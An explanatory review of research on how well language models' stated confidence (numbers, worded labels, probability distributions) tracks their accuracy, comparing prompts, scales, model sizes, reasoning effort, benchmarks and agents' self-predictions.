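If a model's worded and numeric confidence ratings were based on the same internal estimate, they should at least rank its answers similarly. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with five Qwen2.5 models and 3,000 questions per model. One prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another asked for one of five worded labels. A third offered a bet in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. Before running the study, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 between formats as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

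The correlation between numbers and labels was 0.126, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Labels and bets correlated at 0.247, and numbers and bets at -0.069. Knowing that one of these models had stated a high number would be almost no help in predicting which label it would choose for the same question.

Some of the disagreement comes from the numbers having hardly any spread. Of the 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a rank correlation cannot be strong when one of the two lists is nearly constant. But the bets show a conflict that this cannot explain. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains on average by answering when

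$$p-2(1-p)>0$$

which means whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that believed its own 90% would therefore never pass. In the cases where they had stated 90 or higher, the models passed 26.8% of the time.

The study measures consistency and doesn't establish which form is closer to the truth. Its models are also old and small (at most 7 billion parameters), and one, which had no assistant training, used essentially only two of the five labels. Larger models may be more consistent. Training can also help, since in Lin and colleagues' experiment the numeric and worded versions of GPT-3 tended to do well and badly on the same arithmetic tasks. Still, the result is a strong reason not to reuse a threshold from one format in another. A developer who has found that answers labelled "fairly confident" are safe to show cannot assume the same of answers given 75%.

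Some prompts combine numbers with verbal expressions of confidence. The numeric prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* defines 70 as "moderately confident". The model's number may then depend partly on how it interprets that phrase, so the contrast between numbers and words is less sharp than the labels in a results table suggest.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found an advantage for words over numbers when models read expressions of confidence rather than produce them. The researchers inserted these expressions into factual statements and measured the effect on the models' calibration. Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than adding a phrase such as "I'm 0% confident". They suggest that models interpret such numeric phrases less reliably because the phrases appear less often in training text. A model that interprets percentages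 poorly could still produce useful ones when asked.

### Tests on current models

Few studies directly compare hedging with numeric confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues observe that researchers have generally studied hedging, stated confidence and refusal separately, and often on few models. One exception is *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), which compares all three using short stories. The facts in each story either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open. The model can express doubt by using a word such as "might", declining to answer, or giving a low score on a scale from 1 to 5. The logic of the story determines whether the model should be certain, so the researchers don't have to estimate the right level of confidence from the model's accuracy on trivia.

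The newest models in the studies comparing numbers with hedges or worded ratings date from 2025. GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model among them, did better with numbers on both measures. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.723 with a number and 0.528 with requested hedging, and its ECE was slightly lower with a number. GPT-5-mini also did well with numbers in both studies that included it. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC, however, was lower with a number, by an even larger margin, so a developer working with a newer model would need to test both prompts on it.

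## Which prompts and scales make stated numbers more informative?

Most of the comparisons so far used one kind of request, usually for a single number from 0 to 100. Requests can also vary in the scale, how many candidate answers the model must rate, whether it reasons first, and whether it rates the answer in the same reply. The largest measured gains come from making the model divide its confidence among several possible answers, although this can make results worse on maths problems. A 0–20 scale may help a little. Rephrasing the instruction to answer makes very little difference.

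### Why so many replies are 90, 95 or 100

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on eight reasoning datasets and found that most stated numbers were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. They suggest that the models imitate the way people talk about confidence. GPT-4, the best of the five, had an average AUROC of only 0.63 with a simple request. The numbers from small models can be even more uniform. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal request.

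Newer and larger models still choose a few confidence values most of the time. Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), with at least 800 questions in each set. On a 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

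Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. Its accuracy across all questions was 78%, so a stated 100 was almost no help in judging whether a particular answer was correct.

### Does a 0–20 scale help?

Dai and Wang varied the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The prompt always asked for a whole number and defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so changes in accuracy can't explain the differences in confidence.

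Their main measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people perform a task from how well they judge their own performance. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual version, in which $d'$ measures task performance and meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relationship between confidence and correctness. The efficiency ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. Someone with a $d'$ of 2 and a meta-$d'$ of 1.5 has a ratio of 0.75, which means their confidence reflects only part of the information behind their answers.

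The table gives Dai and Wang's ratios, where higher is better, and the ECE averaged over the six models. The average ratio also includes a seventh, older model, Llama 3 8B.

| Scale | Ratio, GPT-5.2 | Ratio, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average ratio, seven models | Average ECE, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
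| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0–20 scale had the best ratio and the lowest ECE for every model. Its lead over the 0–100 scale was statistically significant in each case, though only 0.03 for GPT-5.2. The lead on MMLU stayed the same when Dai and Wang made the output more random, told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, or reversed the meaning of the scale's two ends.

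There are reasons to be cautious about the ratio, however. Dai and Wang's definition of $d'$ departs from the usual one. They compute both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from stated confidence, using the same formula with different cut-offs:

$$z\big(P(c>t\mid\text{right})\big)-z\big(P(c>t\mid\text{wrong})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence rescaled to 0–1, $t$ is the cut-off for "high confidence", and $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones exceed the cut-off, the result is about 2. This measures discrimination reasonably well at one cut-off. But when $d'$ also comes from confidence, the ratio doesn't compare confidence with performance on the task, so it doesn't correct for difficulty as the usual ratio does. A ratio of 0.95 in this study therefore can't be compared with 0.95 in a study that uses the standard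 definition.

Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 for high confidence, which also affect the scales differently. With the 0.9 cut-off, a reply of 95 out of 100 counts as high confidence, but on a 0–10 scale only a 10 does, because 9 out of 10 equals the cut-off and doesn't exceed it. Some of the difference between scales could come from whether the numbers each model gives most often fall above or below the cut-off.

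AUROC would avoid this problem, because it uses every cut-off and, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) notes, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Dai and Wang report AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, and those figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. If Gemini said 100 on 68.4% of questions and was wrong on 21% of those, then 14.4% of all its answers were wrong and rated 100. It got 22% of questions wrong overall, so about 65% of its wrong answers had the maximum rating. A right answer can at best tie with those, which limits AUROC to about 0.57, but the published figure is 0.79. Calculating the limit separately for each dataset raises it to 0.64 at most. The figures for Qwen3-30B, which also said 100 more often than any other number, conflict in the same way. At least one of the published numbers must therefore be wrong or rest on a definition that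 the paper doesn't give.

How much a 0–20 scale improves ECE depends heavily on how the answers are binned. On MMLU, changing from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when Dai and Wang put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-count bins. Most of the apparent gain in calibration for these two models seems to come from how ECE handles clustered numbers.

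The shorter 0–20 scale does at least spread the replies out. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's replies went from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about seven. This could make the numbers more informative, but only a ranking measure such as AUROC could show whether it does. There is no harm in trying the scale, but a developer has little reason to expect much from it without testing it on their own questions.

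### Raised minimums and odd ranges

Dai and Wang found that raising the minimum of the scale doesn't make models that rarely go below 80 use more of it. A scale from 20 to 100 made no significant difference, while one from 60 to 100 lowered GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and doubled its ECE from 0.08 to 0.16. The models mostly kept giving numbers near the top, but the same number represents lower confidence when the minimum is higher. A 95 is 0.95 of the way up a 0–100 scale but only 0.875 of the way from 60 to 100.

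Unusual ranges reduced the models' preference for round numbers without removing it. On a 0–73 scale, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five, compared with 94% on 0–100, and its ratio fell to 0.85. The narrow range of 3 to 38 worked worst. Only seven of its 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of replies, depending on the model. Qwen3-30B also gave numbers well outside that range 21% of the time. Even a 0–97 scale, which is almost the same as 0–100, slightly lowered every model's ratio.

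### Asking for several possible answers

When a model rates only its chosen answer, the rating may not account for other plausible answers. One remedy is to ask for several guesses, each with a probability. Tian and colleagues found that this generally improved calibration. When Xiong and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 with five datasets, the average ECE fell from about 0.41 with a simple request to about 0.18, and AUROC rose from about 0.57 to 0.65. Average accuracy fell from 51% to 45%, so the lower ECE can't have come from better answers.

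The probabilities a model gives for separate guesses can be impossible together, such as 70% for one answer and 40% for another when only one can be right. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* tested a stricter prompt, which asks for a list of possible answers whose probabilities sum to 1. For open questions, the list must include "None of the above" to cover answers the model hasn't thought of. The comparison used three multiple-choice datasets, two of them medical, and two open-ended datasets, one of medical cases and one of questions that combine several facts. The models reasoned step by step under all three prompts.

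| Model and question type | One number: AUROC / ECE | Two guesses: AUROC / ECE | Distribution: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.648 / 0.263 | 0.734 / 0.178 | 0.760 / 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.679 / 0.277 | 0.705 / 0.186 | 0.718 / 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.689 / 0.241 | 0.707 / 0.195 | 0.733 / 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.712 / 0.285 | 0.671 / 0.242 | 0.731 / 0.094 |
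| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.658 / 0.425 | 0.655 / 0.393 | 0.670 / 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.645 / 0.630 | 0.640 / 0.570 | 0.681 / 0.331 |

The distribution prompt did best on both measures in every row, and accuracy varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points between prompts. The gains were smaller for GPT-5-mini, the strongest model in the study. Its average AUROC rose from 0.760 with one number to 0.778 with a distribution, and its ECE fell from 0.154 to 0.104.

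Results on easy questions show that part of the improvement in ECE comes from lower confidence on every question. On one medical exam dataset, where GPT-4.1 got 94% of the questions right, asking for a distribution raised ECE from 0.053 to 0.073 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.029 to 0.096 for DeepSeek-V3. The models became too cautious, but their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.679 to 0.812 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.750 to 0.807 for DeepSeek-V3. Recalibration could correct the excess caution and keep the better ranking.

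Asking for several candidates also improved both measures in Wang and Zhang's tests, described in the previous section.

Maths is the main exception. On competition problems, asking for a distribution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, and raised its ECE from 0.24 to 0.31. A calculation normally leads to one result, so the model has no natural list of rival answers to weigh. The damage was greater in *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026), where asking Mistral 7B for five candidate answers to school maths problems cut its accuracy from 53% to 7% and raised its ECE from 0.45 to 0.82. Qwen2.5 7B also lost accuracy on these problems, but its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The models may have been writing down guesses instead of working through the problems.

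Numbers can also be more widely spread without being more informative. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked 15 model configurations, including recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models, how likely a conclusion was before and after they read a new sentence that made it more or less likely. Jhang used either a single probability from the model or the weighted average of five candidate probabilities. Averaging produced fewer extreme values in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, but in some it also made the model respond less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. The questions have no correct probability, so the experiment can't show which method was better calibrated.

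### Reasoning before the number

Asking a model to reason first often improves its answers without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 51% to 67% and lowered ECE from about 0.41 to 0.25, but AUROC did not improve. ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose because the stated numbers stayed between 80% and 100% while accuracy moved closer to them. The clearest example is GPT-4, which, with reasoning, got 93.6% of a set of school maths problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its wrong answers had the same stated confidence as its right ones.

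Longer reasoning has mixed effects. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* reports results for two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons at length before answering. When the prompt asked for one number, the reasoning version was better calibrated (lower ECE) on all five datasets but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (lower AUROC) on four of them. The paper concludes that long reasoning usually harms confidence estimates, which fits the AUROC results better than the ECE results. The distribution prompt, which makes the model compare alternatives, still improved the reasoning version's average on both measures.

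### Asking in a separate turn

People may find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own, so Xiong and colleagues obtained an answer in one session, then presented it in a new session and asked how likely it was to be correct. On GPT-4, this gave the most consistent improvement of the prompts they tried, although asking for several guesses worked better on GPT-3.5. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024), which had a model judge whether statements were true, also found that asking for the judgement and the uncertainty in two steps instead of one lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

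Asking for confidence in a separate turn is practical because it leaves the answer unchanged. But it can help only if the model's number depends on the answer it is rating, and often it barely does. For example, a model might give about 90% to both 1903 and 1905 as answers to the same question, in which case the number reflects the question more than either answer. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from 11 models and compared the confidence stated for each. On school science questions, confidence differed by only 3 points more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. On questions about famous and obscure subjects, it differed by 7 points more.

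*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked in turn for a model's confidence in each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, instead of only the one it had chosen. A model that gives high confidence to everything does badly on this test, because three of the four options are wrong.

### Paraphrases and suggestive framing

Ordinary paraphrases of the prompt have little effect on stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answers had the same meaning, the stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 1 or 2 points. Some of this stability comes from clustering, since a model that always gives 95 will also give 95 when the prompt is paraphrased.

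Changing the wording of the confidence request may matter slightly more. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions with GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model. The models had to rate their confidence between 0 and 1 under one wording, and accompany their answer with a score on the same scale under the other. The two sets of numbers correlated closely, at 0.84 to 0.88, but a threshold chosen with one wording may not flag the same answers with the other.

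Telling a model to adopt a particular attitude also had little effect in the available tests. Xiong and colleagues began one prompt with "You are a confident GPT" and another with "You are a cautious GPT". The confident prompt gave an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57, and the cautious prompt gave an ECE of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.59. Dai and Wang gave GPT-5.2 the role of a calibrated forecaster, which changed its efficiency ratio by only 0.01.

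Xu and colleagues got more from attitude prompts by combining five, ranging from cautious to highly confident. On a hard set of maths problems, averaging the five replies raised Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC from 0.67 with one neutral prompt to 0.81. However, agreement among five ordinary samples also reached 0.81, so the gain could have come from having five answers to compare. On an easier set, the averaged confidence reached 0.83 and agreement among ordinary samples only 0.70, which suggests that varying the attitude sometimes helps.

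Framing has a clearer effect when it changes the apparent source of a fact. Jhang presented the same new sentence either as something the model had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the "someone said" wording reduced the change in stated probability by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This isn't necessarily a fault, since it is sensible to give hearsay less weight. But when a developer puts search results or a user's claims into a prompt, the way they are introduced is likely to affect the number.

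### A weak prompt and a better one

This is a typical weak request:

> Answer the question, then rate your confidence from 0 to 100.

For a factual question with several plausible answers, the evidence favours something like this:

> Think the question through. List up to four plausible answers, and add "None of these". Give every item a probability, and make the probabilities sum to 1. Choose the item you consider most likely.

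Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 has the strongest support. When *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* removed this rule from the multiple-choice prompt, GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 0.136 to 0.223 and its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.680. On open questions, removing the rule raised its ECE from 0.100 to 0.175 but also raised its AUROC slightly. Software can instead divide the numbers by their total after the model replies. That lowered ECE further on multiple-choice questions, but on open ones it reduced GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674.

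A "None of these" option matters most for weaker models. Removing it raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.100 to 0.126. A weak model is more likely to leave the right answer off its list, and without the option it then has to divide all its confidence among wrong answers. If the model chooses "None of these", the software should treat the reply as a refusal.

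There is no good evidence that "up to four" is the best number of guesses to ask for. When the prompt asked for separate guesses whose probabilities didn't have to sum to 1, asking for two, four or as many guesses as there were options gave similar results. Longer instructions are probably unnecessary too, because a prompt with detailed advice on weighing uncertainties did no better than the short one. The instruction to think first is mainly meant to improve accuracy.

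Dai and Wang tested the 0–20 scale only with one number per answer, so its small advantage may not hold for a list of probabilities. The scale is a more natural choice for maths, where the model could work through the problem and then rate its single result.

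## For which models and tasks does asking for a number help?

Stated numbers are most useful from large models on questions of mixed difficulty. Small models given a plain request state almost the same number every time. On very hard tasks, even strong models state numbers that are far too high, although better answers can still get higher numbers. Few of the studies below tested hedges, so they mostly show when a number is informative rather than when it is better than a hedge.

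### Small models

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (April 2026), Cacioli tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, after preregistering the hypotheses and analysis. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and stated its confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the replies gave a confidence of 95% or more.

Psychologists check whether a person answered a questionnaire meaningfully before interpreting the score, and Cacioli adapted one of these checks for language models. A model fails if, for example, more than 95% of its confidence ratings are on the same side of 50%, or if it gives at least 50% confidence to nearly all its wrong answers. All seven models failed. Two never gave a confidence below 50% in more than 500 replies.

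The check is strict, because a model could rank its answers perfectly and still fail if it never gave a confidence below 50%. AUROC, which has no such cut-off, ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the numbers were slightly informative. But six of the seven models gave a confidence below 95% in fewer than 13% of replies, and the ranking depended largely on those replies. The average confidence across all the models was more informative, since it had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty.

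Cacioli also tried ten worded categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". No model passed with these either, but this is little evidence about worded scales because the prompt was faulty. It asked only for a rating of "the answer above", though there was none, and most models apparently named a category without answering the question. Five models that got 59% to 76% of the questions right with the numeric prompt got only 0.2% to 4.2% right with this one. The other two gave a usable reply only 13.5% and 30.7% of the time.

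These results apply to one plain prompt. However, the distribution prompt from the previous section raised a small model's AUROC only slightly.

### Larger models

In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model had the better (lower) Brier score. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367). Flash-Lite scored worst in the study, although it was one of Google's newest models.

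Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from random guesses at 25% confidence, so a user would have been better off with such guesses.

Larger models also get more answers right, which improves the Brier score by itself. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. The volunteer's numbers were thus much more informative than Gemini's despite the similar scores, though this is only one person.

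A large model's stated confidence may also add little to other signals. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard medical, science and general questions. It also estimated confidence by having a judge model assess whether the right answer was likely to be among a set of candidates, and by measuring how closely the text of the model's reasoning approached a candidate answer. Stated confidence added information to these two signals in only 6 of 18 settings, though it could still be useful alone and is far simpler to obtain.

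### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On school science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

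This happens when confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Michael and colleagues built the LifeEval test to measure the effect. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance for any guess, so the test can vary difficulty without changing the type of question, and nobody has to judge which questions are hard.

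With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points between the two, but stated confidence rose by only 46. In percentages, a straight line through the two results is

$$\text{stated confidence}\approx 29+0.56\times\text{true chance}$$

The models' stated confidence matches their accuracy at about 66%. Their confidence is too high when accuracy is below that level and too low when it is above. The crossing point depends on the task and the models, but any line plotting confidence against accuracy with a slope below 1 gives this pattern.

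Recalibration is risky when the difficulty of the questions changes. A correction fitted on hard questions will usually lower the model's stated confidence, which is the wrong adjustment for easy ones.

### Recent frontier models

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and models are asked to give a confidence level with each answer. Its calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the figure is at least as high as the ECE for the same groups of answers.

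*HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the questions and the answer key, corrected the faults it could resolve, and scored seven models on both versions.

| Model | Accuracy, original / corrected | Calibration error, original / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% / 46.8% | 40 / 32 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 33.4% / 43.3% | 45 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% / 38.8% | 55 / 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% / 48.2% | 56 / 49 |
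| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% / 36.4% | 56 / 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% / 38.2% | 66 / 57 |
| Grok 4.1, fast reasoning | 19.9% / 29.0% | 73 / 63 |

The corrections lowered every model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points, about as much as they raised its accuracy. Errors in the test therefore caused some of the apparent overconfidence, and they may have caused more, because 689 questions remain in doubt.

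Scale AI's choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. It considered a question only if several frontier models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. This favours questions on which models make confident mistakes, so an error of 40 here does not imply a similar error on everyday questions. The first models tested had errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%, and part of the improvement must come from getting more answers right. Accuracy has continued to rise, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

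*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports calibration figures for Fable 5 and five other flagship models on a more ordinary task, in which they searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 82.9% right. Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and got 94.8% of those right. It was less reliable on the 20 answers where its stated confidence was in the 80s, getting only 65% right. ECE calculated from these groups is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5.

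Sánchez's automatic grader probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence, because it marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on another task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' average confidence with their accuracy in judging whether portraits were AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 points too high, while some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. An average gap near zero is weaker evidence of good calibration than a low ECE, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel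 out underconfidence on others. Still, the difference from the document search result shows why a developer cannot rely on one calibration figure for a model across all tasks.

A system card, the report that a company publishes about a new model, can describe how the model handles uncertainty without measuring its stated confidence. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. These results show how willing the model is to answer, not whether it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

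### Reasoning effort

Models trained to reason at length gave much better confidence numbers on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. Their stated confidence also tracked the true chance more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48. Several of the other models were also smaller or older, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a fairer comparison because they share a base model. R1, which reasons at length, had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3.

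In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range for each that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Nine of the models had adjustable reasoning effort, meaning they could be given more time to think.

The models' ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. More effort widened the ranges but, averaged over the models, did not significantly improve accuracy or how often the ranges contained the true value. Model size mattered more, as Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's only 9.5%.

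Refusals and failed replies complicate the comparison between effort levels. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort, because it used up its output limit on thinking, but it answered all of them at high effort. Its low-effort answers scored better, probably because the few questions it answered were easier.

The prompt wording may also explain some of the overconfidence. One of the example prompts asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in surveys normally refers to the error from sampling a limited number of people. A model that used the term this way could give a narrow range even when its estimate was uncertain.

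Results for the GPT-5 family suggest that some reasoning helps but that more adds little. GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, but only to 37% at high effort. Tao and colleagues' improvement for GPT-5, described earlier, also came between minimal and moderate effort. Very long reasoning may even make models more overconfident, as larger reasoning budgets did in work by Lacombe and colleagues that Hobor and colleagues cite.

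### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or editing files. It could save time and money by predicting which tasks it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than random guessing at ranking the tasks by their chance of success. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

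A second experiment tested whether the numbers led to good decisions. Each model received nine work contracts in turn and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $f$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

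$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-f)$$

A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average, however well its stated confidence ranks the tasks. One that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't earns 20 cents per contract.

The models saw the outcome of each contract they accepted. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to accept fewer contracts and earned much more, although they became only slightly better at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. They had previously been too confident to benefit from their ranking. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. For an agent that acts on its own estimates, the level of confidence can therefore matter as much as the ranking.

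Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. After every tool call, the models estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after finishing than after their first step. The Sonnet models' ranking improved early on and then got worse, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and kept rising slowly on those they would fail. For these models, an early estimate was more useful than a late one. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

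A newer and much harder test gave a similar result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of solving each. It could include only problems with an estimate of at least 50%. The researchers then removed problems that others had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine, with computer-checked proofs. Its ECE was 0.513.

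The selection rule must have made the overconfidence look worse, because the test included only problems the model rated at 50% or higher, and problems chosen for their high ratings will include many that the model overrated. Its numbers still helped to choose between problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91. Some of the nine also had linked solutions, which weakens the evidence further.

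### Forecasts and estimates

Asking for a number is useful in forecasting because the probability is the answer, and a forecast that an event "may happen" is too vague to score. The number here gives the chance of the event rather than confidence in an answer, so a low number need not signal doubt. For example, a 20% chance that a bill will pass is the same as an answer of "no" with 80% confidence.

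Calibration varies with the type of forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that every model was overconfident when predicting dates or yes-or-no outcomes. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated, while most of the others were overconfident. Many models also favoured particular dates. For example, Llama 3.3's predictions clustered around mid-2025, which could make it look accurate on events that happened then.

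Forecasting agents can also be underconfident. FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, found signs of excessive caution in an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. One example was a question on whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, for which the agent had found good evidence. If an event has a 95% chance and the agent gives 80%, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.15², or 0.0225. Overstating a probability by 15 points would worsen the score equally. A rule that always lowers a model's numbers would make this agent's forecasts worse.

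For numerical estimates, Hobor and colleagues repaired the models' ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the answers and divided the error in each estimate by the width of its stated range. They then found a multiplier $m$ large enough to cover about 95% of these ratios, and replaced each remaining range of width $w$ with

$$\text{estimate}\pm m\times w$$

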